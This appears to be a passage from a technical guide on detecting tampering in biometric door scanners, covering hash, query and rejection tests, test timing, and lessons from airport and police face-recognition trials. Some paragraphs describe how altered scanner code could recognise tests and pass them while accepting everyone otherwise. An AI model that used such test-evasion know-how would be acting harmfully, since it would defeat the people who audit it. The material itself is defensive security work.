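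### Comparing the checks

The table compares a hash check, a query check and a rejection test on the same faults. We assume the hash check covers the settings as well as the model.

| | Hash or signature | Query check | Rejection test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | stored files and a trusted record of their hashes | original model to prepare the images, then only the answers | negative examples and the scanner's decisions |
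| One altered weight in the file | caught | caught if it changes the answer to a test image | caught if the scanner accepts a negative example |
| One altered weight in memory only | missed | caught if it changes the answer to a test image | caught if the scanner accepts a negative example |
| Threshold lowered from 0.80 to 0.75 | caught | caught if a test image scores between the two | caught if a negative example scores between the two |
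| Approved model accepts everyone | missed | missed | caught |
| Approved model has a backdoor for one outsider | missed | missed | almost always missed |

The query check misses both faults in the approved model because it compares the model's answers with its own earlier ones. A rejection test compares them with the correct answers, so it can reveal that a model was bad from the start. Both checks depend on stored images and expected results, which also need protection. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a comparison is invalid if somebody has tampered with the reference data.

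A hash mismatch shows that a file has changed, but not whether the change matters. Saving the same weights in a different format changes the hash without affecting the scanner's decisions, but editing a few characters in a settings file can lower the threshold enough to let in many strangers. After a mismatch, the operator should stop using the altered files and restore the approved ones, then run rejection tests on an isolated copy of the altered system to find out whom it might have let in.

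Hashes also let operators reuse the results of expensive tests. Suppose a laboratory has made 30,000 impostor comparisons with one version of a scanner's software. If the files in an installed scanner have the same hashes as those the laboratory tested, its classifier will make the same decisions on the same images, and the operator doesn't have to repeat the comparisons. The operator still has to test that scanner's camera and lighting, which the hashes don't cover.

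## Running rejection tests on a live system

After choosing negative examples and recording how the approved scanner scores them, an operator has to decide when to run the tests, how to get the images into a scanner that people are using, and what to do if the scanner accepts one of the images.

### When to test, and who does it

In February 2026 British Transport Police began a pilot of live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of people the police want to find. Under the force's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), engineers record the system's calibration before each deployment, at regular intervals during it, and whenever anyone makes a change. A door scanner needs rejection tests at much the same times, and also at every start-up, because a restart may load the wrong model or reset a setting.

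| Occasion | What to test | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | the complete test set, on an isolated copy | provides the scores for later comparison |
| Start-up | file hashes, then a few stored strangers, before the door can open automatically | the scanner may have loaded the wrong files or settings |
| At intervals | stored and new images, occasionally a live stranger | someone may have changed the model in memory |
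| New model | the complete set again, including enrolled people under wrong names | every score changes |
| New threshold | images that score just below it | other images are unlikely to reveal a small mistake |
| New camera | live strangers and live employees | stored images bypass the camera |
| New or changed template | a fixed group of strangers against that template | one bad template can match many people |

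A new model usually makes the old templates unusable as well. Essex Police (2026) explain in their live face recognition policy that each algorithm has its own kind of template, so a force that changes algorithms has to generate new templates from the original images. An operator who has deleted those images will have to enrol everyone again.

Someone who can't alter the scanner should keep the test images, choose when to run the tests and receive the results. A technician who could alter the scanner and also had the images might change the model and check in advance that it would still pass. The results should go in a log that the scanner can't edit. The log should record the decision, score and reason code for each image, as well as who ran the test, what prompted it and which file hashes were current.

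A missing result should count as a failure. Otherwise an intruder who managed to stop the tests would never fail one.

### How long an alteration goes unnoticed

Suppose the operator tests every T hours, and each test has a chance d of revealing a particular alteration. If the alteration is equally likely to happen at any moment between two tests, the next test comes T/2 hours later on average. If the runs are independent, it takes 1/d runs on average to detect the alteration, and each run after the first adds T hours. The mean delay is therefore

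T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2).

With daily tests and d = 0.25, this gives a mean of 3.5 days. Some alterations last much longer, since the chance of one going undetected through ten daily tests is 0.75¹⁰, or nearly 6%.

| Interval between tests | d = 1 | d = 0.25 | d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 3.5 hours | 4.1 days |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 3.5 days | 99.5 days |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 24.5 days | 1.9 years |

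An always-accept fault belongs in the first column, as long as each test run includes a stranger's scan that passes the earlier checks. The delay in detecting the fault then depends only on the interval between runs.

The formula also helps an operator decide how to spread a limited number of scans over time. If an operator can submit 210 new strangers' scans a week and an alteration admits 1% of strangers, one weekly test with all 210 scans has an 88% chance of revealing the alteration, and the mean delay is 4.5 days. Splitting the scans into seven daily tests of 30 lowers each test's chance to 26% but shortens the mean delay to 3.3 days. Daily tests also shorten the mean delay for an always-accept fault, from 3.5 days to 12 hours.

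These figures assume new images in every run. If the operator submits the same 30 stored images each day, the network gives the same answers, so if the first run misses an alteration, every later run will miss it too. After ten days, the probability of having detected the 1% alteration is 95% with new images but still 26% with the fixed set.

An intruder who knows that the test runs at 3 a.m. every day could avoid detection by restoring the approved model shortly before. If the operator instead runs the test at a random time each day, an alteration that lasts two hours has about an 8% chance of coinciding with a test. Random timing adds at most two hours to the mean delay in detecting an alteration.

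People remain exposed until someone acts on the result, so the total delay also includes the response time. If a test catches a fault on Friday evening but nobody reads the log until Monday, people stay exposed all weekend.

### Planted threats at airports

Airport security already plants test inputs in live work. At many airports, software inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' baggage and records whether the screener notices them. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the inserted threats.

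Screeners should reject threats, so this is a rejection test of human screeners, and a missed threat corresponds to a false accept. The 88% doesn't include false alarms, which mat 
ters because a screener who flagged every bag would catch every threat.

Under an EU regulation, screeners at many airports who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before resuming work. The projected threats also help keep screeners attentive, because people miss more threats when threats are rare. A neural network doesn't lose concentration, so frequent testing doesn't have this benefit.

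Riz à Porta and colleagues also had 51 screeners judge 600 of the test images. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic, either because the software had placed the threat badly or because no terrorist would have put it there. The share was 65% when the threat appeared among loose items in a tray and 8% when it appeared in a bag. Since unrealistic images should be easier to spot, the researchers expect the 88% to overstate how well screeners detect real threats. Obvious fakes would similarly inflate a biometric scanner's measured rejection rate.

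### Volunteers in police trials

British police forces have tested live face recognition by sending people they know past the cameras. Essex Police define a "blue watchlist" in their policy as a list of known people, such as their own staff, who walk through the crowd during a deployment. Being on a watchlist is equivalent to being enrolled, because the system should recognise the person. A blue watchlist therefore tests the system on positive examples and measures missed matches.

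Essex Police commissioned the University of Cambridge to test its live facial recognition system. According to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, 188 actors walked past cameras in active police use in Chelmsford. At the usual threshold of 55, the system identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, and wrong identifications were extremely rare (Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*).

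For the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), 401 volunteers joined the crowds at five police deployments in London in 2022, with instructions to walk past the cameras ten times each. They were not on the live watchlist. The police saved the video, and the laboratory later ran the software on it. With a threshold of 55 and a test watchlist of 18,000 images, the software recognised 89% of volunteers who had a photograph in that watchlist and wrongly matched about 1 in 5,700 of those who didn't.

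The second figure is based on only three volunteers who triggered a false alert, and they did so only against a watchlist of 180,000 images. The laboratory divided the resulting rate by ten to estimate the rate for a watchlist of 18,000.

| Test | Planted input | Result | Error measured | Equivalent at a door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | projected threat | 88% caught | missed threat | false accept |
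| Police, live cameras | actor on the watchlist | 50.7% recognised | missed match | false reject |
| Police, saved video | volunteer on the watchlist | 89% recognised | missed match | false reject |
| Police, saved video | volunteer not on the watchlist | 1 in 5,700 matched | false alert | false accept |

Police forces sometimes publish a third measure, the share of alerts that are correct. Thompson (2019) reports in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that independent researchers found only 8 of 42 matches were correct in trials by London's Metropolitan Police. This share depends on both the system and how many wanted people walk past. For example, if a system with a 90% recognition rate raises 10 false alerts among 10,000 passers-by, about 47% of its alerts would be correct with ten wanted people in the crowd, but only about 8% with one.

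The police plant people on the watchlist because ordinary use tells them little about missed matches. A wanted person who walks past unrecognised doesn't report it, but an officer who stops the wrong person usually finds out. After Essex Police resumed their deployments in 2026, the supplier announced that the system had scanned 353,000 faces without a false match (Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*), but that doesn't show how many wanted people it missed. At a door, people report false rejects but not false accepts, so the operator has to plant negative examples instead.

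### Testing the path that people use

The two police tests used the same supplier's software at the same threshold, but the recognition rate was 89% in one and 50.7% in the other. The sites and cameras were different, and the software versions may have been too, so nobody can attribute the gap to a single cause. The National Physical Laboratory found that even within its own footage, all from bright, sunny days, the rate ranged from 84% to 93% between places and dates. A good result on somebody else's video is therefore weak evidence of how a particular installation will perform.

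Test results from a different product are even weaker evidence. Biometric Update reports that Essex Police had said they would set their threshold at "0.6 or above" to treat demographic groups equally, but that the figure came from tests of another company's software. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* adds that experts criticised the force for relying exclusively on such tests.

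For a door scanner, the production path goes from the camera through the running program, with its current threshold and templates, to the lock. A test program that loads its own copy of the model from disk would miss a change to the weights in the running program's memory. It might also read a different settings file and report a threshold that the door doesn't use.

A test on the live scanner can still mislead if the altered scanner can detect it. What the tester must keep secret depends on what the intruder can change. An intruder who can alter only the model's weights can't make the network behave differently at certain times of day, because its only input is the image. But if they have obtained the test images, they can make sure the altered network still rejects them. An intruder who can alter the code has more ways to detect a test, such as the account that submits the images, the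 connection they arrive through, or thirty rejections in a row. The scanner could then work correctly during tests and accept everyone afterwards. Airport screeners also recognise some projected threat images because they look artificial.

Stored images are particularly difficult to test with because they don't come from the camera. A scanner that checks the origin of its data should refuse them, and a test channel that bypasses the check could let an intruder inject images. The operator can reduce this risk by having the channel accept only images signed by the tester and by preventing its results from opening the door. However, these restrictions also make it easier for altered code to recognise the test.

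Having live strangers try the scanner at unannounced times helps here, because they use the same camera and lock as everyone else. The tester can also save the camera's image of one stranger and send it through the test channel. The two scores should match, apart from rounding differences. If the image scored 0.85 at the door but scores 0.31 in the test channel, the scanner is treating tests differently.

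### New images or a fixed set

A fixed set of test images comes with recorded scores but can leak. New images are harder for an intruder to anticipate, but without recorded scores, the tester can't tell whether a false accept is ordinary or the result of tampering.

Keeping a reference copy of the approved system on a separate, offline computer largely solves this problem. The tester submits each new image to both systems and compares the scores. A clear difference reveals a change, even though nobody has used that image before. If both systems accept a stranger with the same score, the live scanner has probably made an ordinary false accept.

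Both systems would share any fault in the approved version, so the tester must still count how many strangers they accept. The reference copy also needs all approved changes, and its files need the same signature checks as the scanner's.

If the operator has a reference copy, most images in routine tests can be new. A small fixed set is still worth running each time, mainly to show when a change happened. The operator can replace the fixed images from time to time, and should do so at once if someone may have copied them.

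### Whether to test with accepted scans

Kissner advises testers to "try to avoid testing positive inputs" because they might become "another source of possible compromise". He doesn't explain how, but a thief might steal a stored scan that the scanner accepts and print or inject it, and the employee can't replace their iris. A permanent test identity belongs to nobody, so no employee would notice if an intruder used it.

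A scanner that rejects everyone would pass a test made only of negative examples, so the tester also needs evidence that it can still accept people. At a busy door, employees provide this evidence without any stored scans. If the log shows that the scanner admitted people shortly before and after it refused a live stranger, a dead camera is unlikely to have caused the refusal. A scanner that hasn't yet entered service, or one at a rarely used door, lacks this traffic and needs a deliberate positive test.

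Kissner's rule also doesn't cover some dangerous test images. A scan of Anna submitted under Boris's name is a negative example, but a thief could use the same file to enter as Anna. Printed photographs of enrolled volunteers, which testers use to check the artefact detector, carry a similar risk. The operator should avoid keeping usable scans of people who have access, whatever the test. Strangers' scans are much safer, although the operator has to remove a scan from the test set if the person later joins the company.

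Four precautions reduce the risk when a test does need an enrolled person.

| Precaution | How it helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary test identity with no access rights | a match doesn't open any door | someone may grant it rights later, and the lock goes untested |
| Isolated copy of the system | a successful match has no effect outside the copy | stored scans can still leak, and the installed scanner goes untested |
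| Live volunteer | nobody has to store a test scan | scores vary between scans, and the test takes staff time |
| Deletion after use | a thief has less time to steal the scan | backups may survive, and nobody can repeat the test exactly |

A live volunteer is usually the best choice for a positive test of the installed scanner. An employee who already has access can scan their own eye without creating a new credential. Testing every enrolled person under every wrong name requires thousands of combinations, so the operator should run those tests on an isolated copy of the system and delete the scans afterwards.

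A temporary identity is useful when no employee is available, as long as it expires automatically. Under the College of Policing's *Watchlist* guidance, police forces load a watchlist no more than 24 hours before a deployment starts, and their policies must cover review, retention and deletion if the deployment lasts longer. Similarly, the operator could create a test identity just before the test, and the system could delete it within a day.

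### When a test fails

If the scanner accepts an image that it should refuse, the operator needs to limit the damage first and investigate afterwards.

1. The scanner stops opening the door automatically. Employees use another means of access, such as a card and PIN or a guard who checks their identity.
2. The operator disconnects the scanner from the network and saves its memory, files and logs. This has to happen before a restart, which would erase any change that existed only in memory.
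3. An investigator compares the file hashes with the approved ones and submits the failed image to the reference copy.
4. If anything has changed, the operator restores the approved version and repeats the complete set of tests, including one with a live employee.
5. Someone reviews who entered while the scanner may have been faulty.

If the reference copy also accepts the image, and the files, settings and scores all match, the scanner can return to service, with the result recorded as a false accept. An innocent explanation is much less likely if the scanner accepts a fixed image that the approved system used to reject.

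How far back to review the entry log depends on which test failed. If a fixed image passed yesterday and failed today, the change that affected it happened between the two tests. If a new image failed, the change could be older, because earlier tests may have missed it. With daily tests and d = 0.25, the operator would have to look back 11 days to cover about 96% of cases. A hash check that passed during that period narrows the search, but only for changes to the files it covered.

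The other means of access needs protection too. If it is easier to defeat than the scanner, an intruder could deliberately make a test fail and then use the weaker route.

A test on a live system may also have to last a long time. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that after the poor result from Cambridge, the force paused its deployments, asked the supplier for improvements, examined the outcomes of earlier deployments, and waited for the National Physical Laboratory's results, which arrived three months after Cambridge's. The force then asked the Police Chief Scientific Adviser about the threshold. He advised against going above 55, because the system would miss more offenders, and thought the small gain in identifications from lowering it to 51 might not justify the extra false alarms. The force kept the threshold at 55.

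Essex Police's last deployment before the pause was on 26 August 2025, according to Computer Weekly, and the force resumed deployments in April 2026. During those seven months, officers could still look for wanted people in other ways. Employees locked out by a failed scanner, however, need to get in the same morning, so the operator should have cards, PINs or guards ready before the first test.
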